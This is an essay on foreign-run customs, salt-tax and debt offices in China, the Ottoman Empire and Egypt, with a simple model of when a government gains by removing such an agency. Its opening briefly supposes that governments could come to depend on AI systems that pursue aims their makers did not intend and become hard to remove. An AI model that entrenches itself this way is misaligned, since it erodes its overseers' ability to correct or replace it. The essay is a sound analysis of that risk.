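# Competent foreign administration as a route to welcomed dependence, and what it suggests about AI

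## Debt default, pledged taxes and foreign tax collectors

Between the 1850s and the 1940s, foreigners ran customs, salt tax and debt offices inside states that were still formally sovereign. These foreign-run agencies assessed, collected or spent public money. Foreign inspectors assessed the duties in China's treaty ports, British officials came to direct Egypt's finances after the default of 1876, and a council of creditors collected taxes across the Ottoman Empire from 1881. Several of these agencies had a reputation for honesty and regularity that the local tax offices lacked, and some people in the host countries wanted to keep them for that reason.

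The agencies are part of the history of debt and empire, but they also bear on whether competence can create dependence. If an outsider administers a country better than its own officials do, people there may want to keep relying on the outsider because it serves them better than the alternative. This is welcomed dependence. The same could happen with artificial intelligence. A government might hand decisions on taxes, contracts, benefits and permits to AI systems because they made fewer mistakes and took no bribes. It might then be unable to do without them, even if it came to suspect that they were misaligned, meaning that they pursued aims their makers and users did not intend.

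### From loan to foreign collector

A nineteenth-century government that needed money for a war or a railway could sell bonds in London or Paris. Lenders had little recourse if it stopped paying, because a foreign state could plead sovereign immunity, which shields a government from another country's courts. Many borrowers therefore pledged a particular tax, often the customs duties of a major port, and promised to spend the revenue on the debt before anything else.

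Governments have long secured loans by pledging particular sources of income. Flandreau et al., in a working paper on sovereign collateral, cite a twelfth-century loan that the Republic of Venice secured on a salt right and the profits of its mint. Queralt (2020), in *State Building in the Era of International Finance*, examined the prospectuses of 707 government loans floated in London between 1858 and 1914 and found a specific pledge in 169. Colonies seldom gave one because their lenders could go to an imperial court. Sovereign states gave one for 40 per cent of their bonds.

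A pledge resembled a mortgage, but no court could force a government to hand over its customs house, and Flandreau et al. doubt that collateral could help enforce repayment by a sovereign as it does with other borrowers. A pledge did at least show lenders which revenue to watch. Queralt's interest rate data fit that doubt for the years before 1868, when a pledged loan carried an interest rate about three quarters of a percentage point higher than an unpledged loan to the same country, presumably because only shaky borrowers needed to offer a pledge. The difference almost disappeared after 1868, although the data include few loans from before then.

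Lenders had become better organised in the meantime. The London Stock Exchange had long refused to list new bonds from governments in default. In 1868 British investors founded the Corporation of Foreign Bondholders, which gathered information on debtors, negotiated for all the holders of a loan and lobbied the Foreign Office. From the 1870s, as the great powers competed for influence abroad, their governments also became more willing to pressure debtors on investors' behalf.

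When a government stopped paying, the bargaining could take years. Creditors usually made concessions. Between 1870 and 1925 they wrote off an average of 23 per cent of the debt's face value and turned most of the unpaid interest into new bonds at low rates. In exchange they often asked for control of assets, such as a business or a tax. In 1886 Peru ceded its state railways to its bondholders for 66 years, along with up to two million tons of guano. Creditors took control of taxes through a receivership, which puts a debtor state's customs or treasury under officials whom a foreign power or lender names or approves. According to Queralt, *Supersanctions and sovereign debt repayment* (Mitchener and Weidenmier, 2010) found that 28 per cent of defaults between 1870 and 1913 ended in a receivership or, very rarely, in armed intervention. Some contracts set out in advance what creditors could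 take and when. Under a loan of 1892, Bulgaria's creditors could take over two railways six months after a default and sell them after two years.

The rulers who signed knew the risk. Queralt explains their choice by the politics of taxation. People who pay new taxes tend to demand a say in how the ruler spends them, whereas a foreign loan brings money at once and leaves repayment to a successor. Once a pledged tax had gone to the creditors, the government had less revenue and soon needed another loan, with another pledge. In the later book *Pawned States*, Queralt argues that such foreclosures permanently eroded the tax base and unbalanced budgets. This makes the foreign collectors harder to judge, because a state with a weak tax office after twenty years of foreign collection may have had a weak one all along, having borrowed instead of learning to tax.

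### Where the revenue went before

Foreign collectors could look impressive because little of what people paid had been reaching the treasury. Karaman and Pamuk (2010), in *Ottoman State Finances in European Perspective, 1500–1914*, point out that early modern states could not staff their tax offices with salaried officials who followed written rules. They relied instead on intermediaries, who took their income from the taxes they collected. Ottoman cavalrymen, for instance, collected the dues of the villages assigned to them and spent the money on horses, arms and men, so it never entered the central accounts.

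The state collected other taxes through tax farming, selling the right to collect a tax to a private person, who kept whatever exceeded the agreed sum. *Tax Farming in the Nineteenth-Century Ottoman Empire* (Özbek 2018) describes how the system worked before the reforms of 1839. A single farm might cover most of a province's taxes. High officials, governors and moneylenders bid for it in Istanbul, and governors and local magnates then resold it in pieces, through two or more layers of subcontractors, each of whom needed a margin. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, by most observers' estimates, intermediaries kept more than half of the gross receipts. Karaman and Pamuk stress that low tax rates did not cause the treasury's low revenue. A collector who shortened the chain of intermediaries could therefore raise the treasury's income without raising taxes.

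Tax farmers were hard to remove because they did more than take a share of the revenue. They paid the state part of the money early in the season, using cash advanced by Istanbul moneylenders, and they bore the loss when a harvest failed. In 1840 the Ottoman government replaced them with its own directors of revenue, and the advances stopped. Much of the tithe, the tax on crops, came in as produce, which the state had nowhere to store and no good way to move. Some directors abused their posts, peasants in several provinces revolted, and within about three years the government was selling tax farms again.

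The Ottoman government's next steps are a better guide to what a state could manage on its own. It divided the tax farms into smaller ones, eventually covering single villages, and supervised the auctions more closely. Between 1841 and 1911 its revenue rose fivefold in nominal terms and threefold after inflation, so Özbek rejects the view that Ottoman tax farming was simply backward. Ottoman officials were not responsible for all of that rise, because part of it came after 1881, when creditors managed nearly a third of the empire's revenue sources. Before then, officials had already begun collecting salt revenue without any tax farmers. Bayraktar (2023), in *Salt of the Empire*, shows that the government banned salt imports, put the saltworks under a central state monopoly from March 1862 and collected the revenue at the point of sale. Smuggling and bad roads reduced the proceeds, but the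 monopoly was working when the creditors took it over in 1881. Historians who relied on the bondholders' correspondence had largely omitted its earlier history.

### Three degrees of control

Foreign control of a state's money came in three degrees, and which one a country had affects much of the argument over dependence.

The lightest arrangement was receiving pledged money. Under a London loan of 1862, Morocco pledged half of its customs revenue. Moroccan officials went on collecting the duties, and special commissioners appointed by Britain received the interest money at least six weeks before each payment was due. The commissioners could see at once if the money failed to arrive, but they did not run the customs. Morocco kept its native capacity, meaning its ability to do the work with its own staff, records and methods.

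Some agencies went further and collected the tax themselves, which meant hiring assessors, keeping registers, inspecting cargoes or saltworks and chasing smugglers. The skills this work required therefore developed inside an office that answered to foreigners. Local people might fill most of the posts, but how much of their skill the host state could later use depended on how high they could rise.

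British officials in Egypt came to direct the whole budget, approving or vetoing spending on the army and schools as well as the debt. A finance ministry under such control loses practice in deciding how to spend money as well as in raising it.

Scholars disagree on whether foreign control improved administration. Mitchener and Weidenmier find that countries improved their fiscal discipline after foreign control was imposed and became much less likely to default on their new bonds. Queralt concludes that tax administrations did not improve under bondholders' control. These findings can both be right, because a receiver who pays the bondholders first improves a country's record as a debtor even if he collects no more revenue than his predecessors did.

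### The argument and the people in it

The case for thinking that a competent outsider becomes impossible to dismiss runs in four steps:

1. The agency collects more than the offices it replaced.
2. After its own costs and the debt payments, it hands the host government a surplus, and ministries, soldiers and lenders come to count on that money.
3. Native capacity decays, because the officials who used to do the work retire or leave and nobody keeps up their records and methods.
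4. Removing the agency would now cost more than it would bring, so even a government that dislikes it leaves it alone.

Each step can fail. The extra money may come mostly from the agency's first claim on the tax, or from the warships behind it, rather than from skill. The creditors may take nearly everything, leaving little surplus to rely on. The decay of local capacity is the least certain step, because an agency that trains local staff produces people who could replace it.

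The argument about reliance also leaves unclear who relies on the foreign collectors. A ruler gains a predictable income and a better chance of new loans, but he loses the posts and tax farms with which he used to reward his allies. His finance ministry gets regular payments but now has a rival in collecting taxes. Among local lenders, those who lived by advancing cash to tax farmers lose their business, while those who hold the state's bonds get paid. In the Ottoman Empire, local creditors stood with the Europeans who took over the salt revenue. Taxpayers may prefer a fixed assessment to a tax farmer's demands, although an honest collector is harder to evade and may end up taking more.

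The wider public mostly saw foreigners controlling the nation's finances. Queralt notes that people regarded the surrender of public assets as a national humiliation, and that Portugal, negotiating over its default in 1902, asked the bondholders not to disclose the full terms. Receiverships needed the host government's approval, but the host often gave it under pressure from the creditors' governments, so approval is poor evidence that a receivership was welcome. Honduras, where the authorities welcomed a receivership, looks like an exception.

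### When removal pays

Whether a government gains by removing an agency depends on five quantities, all per year and all in money. F is the surplus it receives from the agency. N is what a native replacement would yield, also after debt payments. L is the loss from dearer credit or from reprisals by the creditors' governments. S is the cost of switching, spread over the years. V is the value the government places on control, or the income it would give up each year to have the office in its own hands. The government gains by removal when

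**N + V > F + L + S**

Under the dismissal condition, the government gains from removing the agency only if the value it places on control, V, exceeds the net cost of removal. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agency hands over 10 a year, a native office would yield 7, and reprisals and switching cost 1 each. Removal then costs 12 and brings in 7, so V must exceed 5. If native capacity decays until a replacement would yield only 4, V must exceed 8. A government that values control at 6 throughout would gain from removing the agency in the early years but not later.

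Training local staff has the opposite effect. If the agency promotes local people until a native office could match its yield, V only has to be large enough to offset the losses from reprisals and switching.

| Invented example | F | N | L | S | V must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency newly in place | 10 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Native capacity has decayed | 10 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Local staff fully trained | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
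| Staff trained, creditors threaten force | 10 | 10 | 6 | 1 | 7 |

In the last row, the native office would do just as well as the foreign one, yet the bar to removal is almost as high as after decay. A government in that position keeps the agency out of fear. Only a gap between F and N is evidence of dependence on competence, since a historical agency that survived for decades may have survived because of either competence or fear.

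The result also depends on how long decision-makers expect to stay in office. If switching has a one-time cost of 5, a government that expects to last five years counts it as 1 a year. A minister who expects to last one year counts all 5, so in the first example V must exceed 9. Short-lived governments will therefore tend to leave an agency in place, much as they tend to borrow. If the government repudiates the debt along with the agency, N rises because the debt payments stop, but L rises too.

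N is the hardest figure to obtain because nobody can observe a native replacement while the agency is doing the work. The agency's own officers and the creditors they served were often best placed to estimate it, but they had reason to guess low. Histories based on bondholders' letters leave out the Ottoman salt monopoly, which suggests how far off such a guess could be. The agency's chiefs also influenced the true figure, and therefore how much would be lost by dismissing them, because they chose whom to hire and how far a local clerk could rise.

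## The Chinese customs service under foreign inspectors, 1854–1911

Foreign inspectors first took over China's customs houses because a rebellion had stopped the collection of duties, not because of a loan or default. The Chinese government kept them on for the next forty years, while it owed foreign lenders relatively little. The service therefore shows how a foreign-run agency fared before creditors had much of a stake in it, and what changed once they did.

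### A stopgap at Shanghai

The Treaty of Nanjing, which ended the First Opium War in 1842, opened five Chinese ports to British merchants, who were to pay duty under an agreed tariff. But provincial officials kept adding their own charges on top of it, and foreign merchants, according to an account quoted in *Foreign Financial Control in China*, took to smuggling and "fraudulent devices for the evasion of duties".

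In 1853, during the civil war known as the Taiping Rebellion, a secret society called the Small Swords captured the walled city of Shanghai and drove out the Chinese customs collectors. Foreign diplomats hoped that the Qing dynasty would put down the rising. The historian Horowitz writes in *The Chinese Maritime Customs Service, 1854–1949* that they feared untaxed trade would bring down the treaty system in the meantime. On 29 June 1854 the taotai, the senior Chinese official at Shanghai, met the British, American and French consuls and agreed to take on three foreign inspectors. He formally appointed them, but each consul chose one, and Brunero calls the taotai's part token in *Britain's Imperial Cornerstone in China*. Foreign traders grumbled that only Shanghai had such strict customs, but the local Qing officials approved of the inspectors enough to keep them after the rising collapsed.

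The Second Opium War led to the system's spread to other ports. Trade rules that China accepted in 1858, during the war, laid the basis for a foreign inspectorate. In 1859 the imperial commissioner at Shanghai appointed Horatio Nelson Lay, a former British vice-consul, as Inspector General of the service. That October Lay's system reached Guangzhou (Canton), which British and French forces had seized. By the end of 1863 the service had customs houses in eleven ports.

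The Qing court could have abolished the inspectorate after the peace of 1860. In 1861 it created a foreign office, the Zongli Yamen, whose officials were unsure about Lay's organisation until they saw how it worked. When a foreign ship arrived, Lay's staff examined the cargo and calculated the duty. The merchant then paid the money into a Chinese customs bank, and the staff reported the assessment to Beijing. Until 1911 the service assessed duties but did not hold the money, so its staff had little chance to steal it. The Zongli Yamen could also check what the provinces passed on against the reported assessments. As a result, Horowitz writes, the central government controlled its customs revenue more firmly than its other taxes.

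The inspectors' strongest Chinese supporters were in Beijing, because the court needed money to fight the Taiping and local officials, according to *Foreign Financial Control in China*, were unwilling to hand over what they had collected for it. The book also cites H. B. Morse, a former officer of the service, who thought the service had grown out of the Chinese government's needs rather than demand from foreign merchants. Morse's view fits the court's decision of 1861 better than the meeting of 1854, at which three consuls picked the staff.

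### Lay's fleet

In 1862, with the Zongli Yamen's approval, Lay began buying a flotilla of steam gunboats for the war against the Taiping. In January 1863, in London, he signed an agreement with Sherard Osborn, a British naval officer, who was to command the ships for four years. Osborn would take orders only from Lay, and even the emperor's orders would count only if Lay passed them on.

Officials in Beijing and the provinces rejected the agreement. Prince Gong, the leading figure at the Zongli Yamen, complained to the British minister that China would have spent several millions "without obtaining an atom of power". The Chinese side drew up five articles to replace it, but Lay refused to yield. According to Horowitz, he also demanded power and status within the government and threatened to take over collecting the duties. After a brief discussion with foreign diplomats, the court dismissed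 him on 15 November 1863, and no foreign government tried to save him. The ships went back to Britain.

The court dismissed Lay in 1863 but kept the post of inspector general. This was easy to do because no loan contract yet protected the administration of the customs and Lay's deputy already knew the work. The deputy was Robert Hart, a 28-year-old from Northern Ireland who had spent long periods in Beijing and got on well with the Zongli Yamen. Prince Gong welcomed his appointment and warned him to be "still more careful and diligent".

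### "A Chinese and not a Foreign Service"

Hart took the warning seriously. In 1864 he sent a 24-point circular to his commissioners, who ran the customs houses. He told them to always remember that theirs was "a Chinese and not a Foreign Service", and to avoid offending Chinese officials or ordinary people. Each port also had a Chinese superintendent of customs, and the commissioner answered to both the superintendent and Hart. A commissioner would often know more about foreign trade than the superintendent did, but Hart wanted commissioners to offer that knowledge as advice and otherwise stay in the background.

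This deference gained Hart more than Lay's demands had. Within two years the Zongli Yamen asked Hart to move his headquarters to Beijing permanently, a privilege Lay had demanded. Hart even planned a uniform, including a French-style cap with a coloured knob on top to show rank, so that his staff could appear before Chinese officials in comparable dress.

Hart still believed that foreigners had much to teach China. The same circular reminded staff that they represented "a civilization of a progressive kind" and should win Chinese interest in it by example. Horowitz (2006) recounts in *Politics, Power and the Chinese Maritime Customs* that in November 1865 Hart handed the Zongli Yamen a long memorandum that criticised corruption and inefficiency at every level of Chinese government and called for tax reform. Hart ran the customs well but could not remake the rest of the Qing state to match,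 and *Foreign Financial Control in China* treats the customs as the one part of the administration where reform on Western lines succeeded.

The historian John King Fairbank, whose work Brunero discusses, gave another reason the court accepted Hart. He called the arrangement synarchy, or joint administration by Chinese and foreigners, and found precedents for it from long before the treaties. In his account, the court was placing Westerners within a familiar framework where it could watch and limit them.

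### Keeping the staff honest

Separating assessment from payment prevented the simplest kind of theft. An assessor could still take a merchant's bribe to record a lower duty, and Hart dealt with that risk mainly through how he managed his staff.

Hart had doubts about the foreigners available in China, so he recruited educated young men in Europe and the United States, and the service's London office set an examination to screen out unsuitable candidates. Most recruits were British, but Hart encouraged other nationals to apply and promoted many of them, so that the service would not look like an arm of Britain. In 1864 his twelve commissioners were five Britons, three Americans, three Frenchmen and a German. Recruits began Chinese lessons on arrival, and those who wanted to stay and be promoted had to gain some command of the spoken and written language.

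These men formed the indoor staff, who handled the paperwork and calculated the duties. They had good pay and the prospect of a commissioner's post, and a dishonest officer risked losing both. The outdoor staff, who boarded ships and examined cargo, had much less to lose. In 1917 the journalist G. E. Morrison complained of the indoor staff's "excessive pay" and the outdoor staff's "wholly inadequate pay". A. H. Rasmussen, a sailor who joined the outdoor staff in 1905, called the service the Foreign Legion of the Far East and thought some of his colleagues were fugitives living under false names. He admitted in his memoirs that when he searched trading junks at night, he often let a moderate amount of contraband through out of sympathy for the crews.

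Hart moved foreign staff between ports before they could form close ties with local merchants, and he used the threat of a transfer as a punishment. Even so, one of his deputy commissioners, a senior member of the well-paid indoor staff, embezzled customs funds.

The basic audit compared what the customs houses recorded merchants as owing with what the banks received. The closer accounting that Brunero describes, with weekly transfers of revenue from the larger ports, mostly dates from after 1911. Hart also had a statistical department in Shanghai, with its own press, publish regular reports on trade and taxation. A merchant or consul who knew what had passed through a port could compare it with the printed returns, which made large omissions risky.

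All these rules applied to the people below Hart, but little restrained Hart himself. He reported to the Zongli Yamen, everyone else reported to him, and he alone decided promotions and transfers. He brought in his brother and his brother-in-law, Robert Bredon, and promoted both quickly. Of the seven men Brunero lists as commissioners in 1911, six had served between 16 and 37 years before reaching that rank, while the seventh, Hart's nephew Frederick Maze, had served less than ten.

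The courts could also do little to check the Inspector General's foreign staff. Under extraterritoriality, the treaty right of foreigners to answer only to their own country's courts, Chinese judges had no power over them. US State Department records show that American diplomats held in 1864 that a consular court also could not try an American customs officer for acts done under orders in the line of duty. If such a dispute could not be settled locally, it went to Beijing as a diplomatic question. Everyday discipline therefore depended heavily on the Inspector General's judgement and honesty, and the only tested way to replace a bad Inspector General was the one the imperial court had used on Lay.

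### Revenue and extra duties

From the 1850s to 1949, the service provided 30 to 50 per cent of central government revenue, according to *Hans van de Ven on the Chinese Maritime Customs Service*. The share was high partly because Beijing had a weak hold on other taxes, and money that stayed in the provinces did not count as central revenue. It is also hard to say how much of the customs revenue came from better assessment, because growing trade would have brought in more duty under most collectors. The Zongli Yamen observed in 1898 that trade and revenue had both risen steadily since the ports opened.

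The court came to rely on customs revenue, which paid for much of the self-strengthening programme, the Qing effort to modernise the country's defences and industry. The revenue also served as security for a few foreign loans, including some for the general Zuo Zongtang's campaign to reconquer Xinjiang. In these decades the surplus went largely to purposes the government chose.

Hart's staff meanwhile took on work that had little to do with tariffs:

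- They built and ran lighthouses, maintained harbours, drew up charts and carried out quarantine.
- They accompanied Chinese missions abroad, including the investigations into the treatment of Chinese labourers in Cuba and Peru, and organised Chinese exhibits at world fairs.
- They bought arms. In October 1874 the government told Hart to acquire a gunboat, eleven years after Lay's fleet had gone home.
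- They founded a national postal service in 1896.
- After 1900 they took over the collection of some duties on Chinese shipping, the so-called native customs.

Hart helped settle several diplomatic crises, and James Duncan Campbell, who ran the London office, served as an informal channel to European governments and banks. Few Chinese officials knew Western languages well or had much experience of Western practices, so this help was hard to replace. Each new task made the service harder to do without, but tasks could also be removed from it, as when the post office became a separate service in 1911.

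### Chinese staff who stayed clerks

Whether China could have replaced the foreigners depended on what its own people learned inside the service. In 1895 Hart employed 735 foreigners and 3,471 Chinese. By 1907, after the service had expanded into the post and the native customs, there were 1,387 foreigners and 12,389 Chinese, and the Chinese share of the staff had risen from about 83 to 90 per cent. But in both years the service list included hardly any Chinese indoor staff above the rank of clerk. Chinese clerks had begun as interpreters and go-betweens. The customs officer and historian Stanley Wright noted that they also kept costs down by doing routine office work on moderate salaries.

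Horowitz thinks Hart could plausibly argue in the 1860s and 1870s that too few Chinese had the languages or schooling for senior posts. By the 1910s that was no longer true. Well before then, Qing officials had complained that after forty years Hart had made no serious effort to bring Chinese into the managerial grades.

Hart predicted that the service would keep foreigners as long as they were "useful, subordinate, and wanted", that Chinese control would grow, and that the foreigners would eventually disappear from the service. But he took no serious steps to prepare for their departure. Thousands of Chinese learned the routine work, but they had no chance to learn how to run a port or the whole service, because Hart kept those jobs for foreigners. China's native capacity thus did not decay in the way assumed in the argument about dependence.

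### From convenience to obligation

In 1922 Francis Aglen, who had succeeded Hart, divided the service's history into stages. At first, he wrote, it had been "a purely Chinese institution". After 1895 "the loans came", and it became a foreign interest as well, although the Chinese government's interest still predominated. In his third stage, after 1911, the service was nearly independent of the government.

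After defeating China in 1895, Japan demanded an indemnity of 200 million taels (a unit of silver), and China borrowed abroad to pay it, pledging the customs revenue. Two of the largest loans, in 1896 and 1898, were for £16 million each and came from British and German banks. Under their terms, as the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told Parliament in October 1906, the Chinese government had undertaken to keep the administration of the customs as it was then constituted for as long as the loans ran (Hansard 1906). The Zongli Yamen had chosen to keep the inspectorate in 1861, but its successors now had to keep it during the loans, whether or not it still served them well. In the dismissal condition, the loans raised L, the loss from more expensive credit or reprisals, without changing the quality of the service.

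China soon made a promise about the Inspector General's nationality. On 17 January 1898 the British minister, Sir Claude MacDonald, told the Zongli Yamen that his government considered it vital to British commerce that the post always go to a Briton, and asked for written confirmation. Rockhill (1904), in *Treaties and Conventions with or concerning China and Korea, 1894-1904*, prints the two replies. In the first, dated 10 February, the Zongli Yamen noted that British merchants paid nearly 80 per cent of the duties on foreign trade, and praised Hart as just, experienced and upright. The Zongli Yamen said that if Hart ever had to go home, China would examine trade at the ports. If British merchants were in the majority, it would ask Hart to recommend an Englishman "of equal ability" and appoint him after making inquiries.

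The second reply came three days later and was much shorter. It said that an Englishman would continue to hold the post unless another country's trade at Chinese ports came to exceed Britain's, and it dropped the references to ability and to inquiries. Hart had held the post because the court trusted him, but it was now reserved for an Englishman as long as Britain led in trade, regardless of how the service was run. Britain could lose that lead. Brunero reports that British trade produced 54.8 per cent of the revenue at Shanghai in 1912, but that by 1918 Japan had overtaken it there, with 45.5 per cent against 31, before Britain regained the lead after the war.

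The largest claim came from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900, an uprising against foreigners that ended with foreign armies in Beijing. The settlement of 1901 required China to pay the powers 450 million taels, with interest, over 39 years, and customs revenue again served as security. Chang and Kao's *Modern China's financial obligations and strategies, 1901–1925* (2023) puts the yearly instalment between 1902 and 1910 at 18.8 million taels. China paid another 23.6 million a year on its earlier foreign debts, from customs revenue and an internal tax on goods in transit.

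### The edict of 1906

By 1906 Chinese nationalists were openly suspicious of the service, and the British minister had been pressing his own candidates to succeed the ageing Hart. On 9 May an imperial edict moved the customs from the foreign ministry, the successor to the Zongli Yamen, to a new Bureau of Revenue. The government was reorganising many of its departments and could present the transfer as administrative tidying. Horowitz regards it as a clear attempt to reduce the service's influence. Foreign diplomats protested, but the government held firm. Hart kept quiet, and the transfer went smoothly.

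The service's transfer from one Chinese department to another also raised the question of what China had promised its lenders. In October a British member of Parliament asked whether China was observing the conditions of the 1896 and 1898 loans. Grey replied that the move was not necessarily more than a change of form and had so far made no difference to Hart's administration. On that reading, China could choose which ministry supervised the Inspector General but could not easily change how he ran the service, including the appointments Qing officials had complained about. When Hart went on leave in 1908 and did not return, Bredon stood in for him. In 1910 the bureau chose Aglen, another Briton and Hart's protégé, to run the service.

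### Performance and criticism

The service's reputation for honesty rests on fairly good evidence. Van de Ven points out that even hostile Chinese historians, who associate the service with imperialism, praise its lack of corruption. Horowitz, who is frank about Hart's favouritism, still describes an efficient organisation that both Chinese and foreigners respected. The cases of embezzlement and indulgence towards smugglers show ordinary failings, but they do not suggest that the service's officers lived off the revenue, as the intermediaries in the old Ottoman tax farms had.

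The detailed record is less independent than it looks. Stanley Wright, whose histories are among the fullest on the service's revenue, was one of its own officers, and its statistical department published his first book on the subject. Aglen once sent word that Wright must be careful not to go beyond what the book said when discussing finance with a bank or the Foreign Office. Brunero doubts that the book would have been published if it had departed from the line senior officers accepted. Her own study relies on English-language sources. *Sir Robert Hart and the Writing of Modern Chinese History* (Chang, 2020) describes how even Hart's private papers have divided Chinese and American historians.

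Chinese critics objected more to the terms the officers enforced than to their conduct. The treaty powers held China's import tariff at about 5 per cent, and the government could not raise it as its needs grew. An honest assessor made foreign merchants pay the full duty but also guaranteed that they would pay no more. Brunero argues that the service would never have existed without the treaties and the gunboats that backed them. Other foreigners also suspected Britain, and the American minister, Anson Burlingame, complained that Britons were coming to dominate the service.

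After 1901 Chinese intellectuals and politicians also accused the court of treason for using tax revenue to buy the foreign powers' support. Chang and Kao defend the payments as a policy of appeasement that kept relations with the powers peaceful for almost a quarter of a century. Hart insisted that he served China, which made his own part in the payments awkward. He suggested how the court might negotiate a settlement of the indemnity, and his priority was to make sure that China could still pay its instalments if the price of silver fell.

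The charge that the service was an instrument of the treaty powers is therefore much stronger for the years after 1895 than for those before. Until then the court had dismissed one Inspector General, trusted another and spent most of the revenue as it wished. Its reliance on the service in those decades can fairly be called welcomed dependence, at least in Beijing. The officers who assessed duties in 1905 were probably no less honest than their predecessors, but much of what merchants paid now went to foreign creditors, and the government had signed away its freedom to reorganise the service. Shanghai's foreign community paid for a statue of Hart that went up on the city's waterfront in 1914.

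## British control of Egyptian finance, 1876–1919

Egypt's creditors came before its foreign officials, whereas in China the officials arrived decades before the large loans. Within six years, a struggle partly over Egypt's budget ended in a British invasion. The British officials who then directed the finances avoided a second bankruptcy, cut taxes and built up reserves. Their chief, Lord Cromer, took this record as proof that most Egyptians were content with foreign control.

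### Creditors, controllers and an army

Egypt in the 1870s was a self-governing province of the Ottoman Empire under a hereditary ruler, the khedive. Khedive Ismail had borrowed heavily in Europe, and by decrees in 1876 he pledged part of the revenue to the debt and kept the rest for running the government. The pledged money went to a new creditors' debt office, the Caisse de la Dette Publique, run by four commissioners, one each from Britain, France, Austria and Italy. Unlike the later Ottoman debt council, the Caisse did not collect taxes itself. Cromer (1908) explains in *Modern Egypt* that Egyptian officials collected the pledged taxes and had to pay them to the commissioners, and that the government needed the commissioners' consent for any new loan. After a settlement with the creditors in 1880, the commissioners could also sue the government in the Mixed Courts, which heard Europeans'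 civil claims against Egyptians and the Egyptian state.

The Caisse received money but did not draw up the budget. In November 1876, Ismail gave two controllers-general, one British and one French, a share in that work. The government still had to declare itself insolvent in 1879, and Ismail lost his throne to his son Tewfik.

Opposition to foreign control gathered around an army officer, Ahmad Urabi. In February 1882, according to Hansard, a member of the British Parliament asked about a law, reported in that morning's newspapers, that transferred control of the budget from the ministers and the controllers to an Egyptian Chamber of Delegates. British troops invaded that summer. In *Egypt's Occupation*, the historian Jakes gives two reasons for the invasion: to secure payment on the debt and to crush Urabi's movement for constitutional rule and Egyptian control of the country's finances.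 The army stayed for decades, a reprisal that forms part of L in the dismissal condition.

### Advice that ministers could not refuse

Britain did not annex Egypt. The khedive and his ministers remained in office, and Lord Dufferin, whom London sent to reorganise the government, wanted Egyptians to keep the public posts. His solution, according to *Europe and Africa*, was to put European advisers without legal authority in every branch of the administration. The most important, the Financial Adviser, had no executive powers, and Cromer admits that nobody ever defined his duties precisely.

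The adviser's influence began with a seat at the Council of Ministers. He heard what ministers were planning, often on matters unrelated to finance, and could object before they decided. Because the Egyptian government employed him, he could speak as a colleague, which ministers found easier to accept than a demand from a British diplomat. He also kept the British consul-general informed, and the consul-general could take up a serious dispute with the minister directly. Evelyn Baring, who became Lord Cromer in 1892, was consul-general from 1883 to 1907.

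A minister who still refused could lose his post. In January 1884 the British foreign secretary, Lord Granville, wrote that ministers and provincial governors who did not follow British policy on important questions would have to leave office. When a member of Parliament quoted this instruction nineteen years later and asked whether it still applied, the government answered that its policy had not changed (Hansard, 1903). Hansard also reports that Granville told the House of Lords in 1885 that Britain had the right to advise Egypt because its army was occupying the country.

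Cromer thought that the best advisers relied on persuasion and rarely asked for diplomatic support. He wrote that a skilful adviser could make Egyptian ministers feel the presence of British troops without flaunting it. Smooth relations between ministers and advisers are therefore weak evidence that the ministers agreed with the advisers. In the early years, relations were not smooth. The Spectator complained in *Nubar Pasha* in April 1884 that three prime ministers had rebelled one after another, and called the arrangement a "make-believe method of government".

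Abbas II, who succeeded Tewfik in 1892 at the age of seventeen, tried to choose his own prime minister. In January 1893 he dismissed the incumbent, Mustafa Fahmi, whom he thought too English. Cromer (1915) recounts in *Abbas II* that he asked London for more troops and got them. Riaz Pasha became prime minister but resigned after Abbas gave way in a further confrontation, and by the end of 1895 Mustafa Fahmi was back in office. Britain now decided which Egyptian ministers could stay, whereas the Chinese court had been able to dismiss its foreign Inspector General in 1863.

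Egyptian taxpayers had even less say. Under Dufferin's law of May 1883, a Legislative Council of thirty members, fourteen of them government appointees, could comment on the budget. Ministers did not have to follow its views, and it could not discuss the debt payments. A larger assembly had to approve any new direct tax, but it had to meet only once every two years and met in private. According to Country Studies, the Chamber of Delegates that had tried to take over the budget in 1882 no longer existed.

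### Half of every surplus

The Caisse survived the occupation and also limited what the British advisers could do. It gained a German and a Russian commissioner in 1885, when the European powers guaranteed a new loan of £9 million and fixed the amount that Egypt could spend on administration. The commissioners used the pledged taxes first to pay the debt and then to make up any shortfall in the permitted spending. They kept half of what remained and gave the other half to the government. The government therefore had to collect £20 to spend £10 above the limit.

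In 1892 revenue exceeded expenditure by £E769,000 (the Egyptian pound, £E, was worth about £1.025). Under the commissioners' calculation, the government was free to use only £E179,000 of this. From 1888 the commissioners could put their share into a reserve fund and make grants from it, but those grants were open to challenge. In 1896 a majority of the commissioners granted £E500,000 towards a military campaign in Sudan. A lawsuit followed, and the Egyptian government repaid the money.

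Cromer complained that each commissioner in an international administration would rather see nothing done than let a rival country gain by it. He thought one official with a few clerks could have done the Caisse's necessary work. An international board also ran the railways, and two British experts found in 1887 that no single person was responsible for managing them. Cromer thought the railways were close to breaking down by 1904, when an agreement between Britain and France opened the way to reform. The government then took over the railways, and the Caisse's role was reduced to receiving debt payments.

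He had an obvious interest in blaming the other powers for what his own officials had failed to do. But the rule on surpluses did double the cost of any improvement, and foreigners had devised it. Foreign control could evidently make an administration worse, so Egypt's recovery needs a more specific explanation.

### Cromer's figures for 1883 and 1906

Egypt struggled to avoid bankruptcy until about 1888. Over the next eighteen years, its treasury ran surpluses totalling more than £27 million. Cromer summed up the change by comparing 1883, his first year as consul-general, with 1906, his last full year. The last two rows of the table are calculated from his figures.

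| | 1883 | 1906 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | £E8.935m | £E15.337m | +72% |
| Expenditure | £E8.554m | £E12.393m | +45% |
| Public debt | £96.5m | £87.4m | −9% |
| Yearly debt charge | £4.268m | £3.368m | −21% |
| Debt charge as a share of revenue | 47% | 21% | |
| Revenue left after the debt charge | £E4.8m | £E12.1m | +153% |

In 1883 the debt charge was £E4.16 million, or 47 per cent of revenue. By 1906 it had fallen to £E3.29 million, or 21 per cent of a much larger revenue. If revenue had stayed at its 1883 level, the lower charge would still have taken 37 per cent of it, so revenue growth lightened the burden more than the fall in the charge did.

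The government also cut direct taxes by nearly £2 million a year. It abolished the duties on goods entering towns and the salt tax, which had fallen hard on the poor, and it reduced postal and railway rates. The only tax it raised was the tobacco duty.

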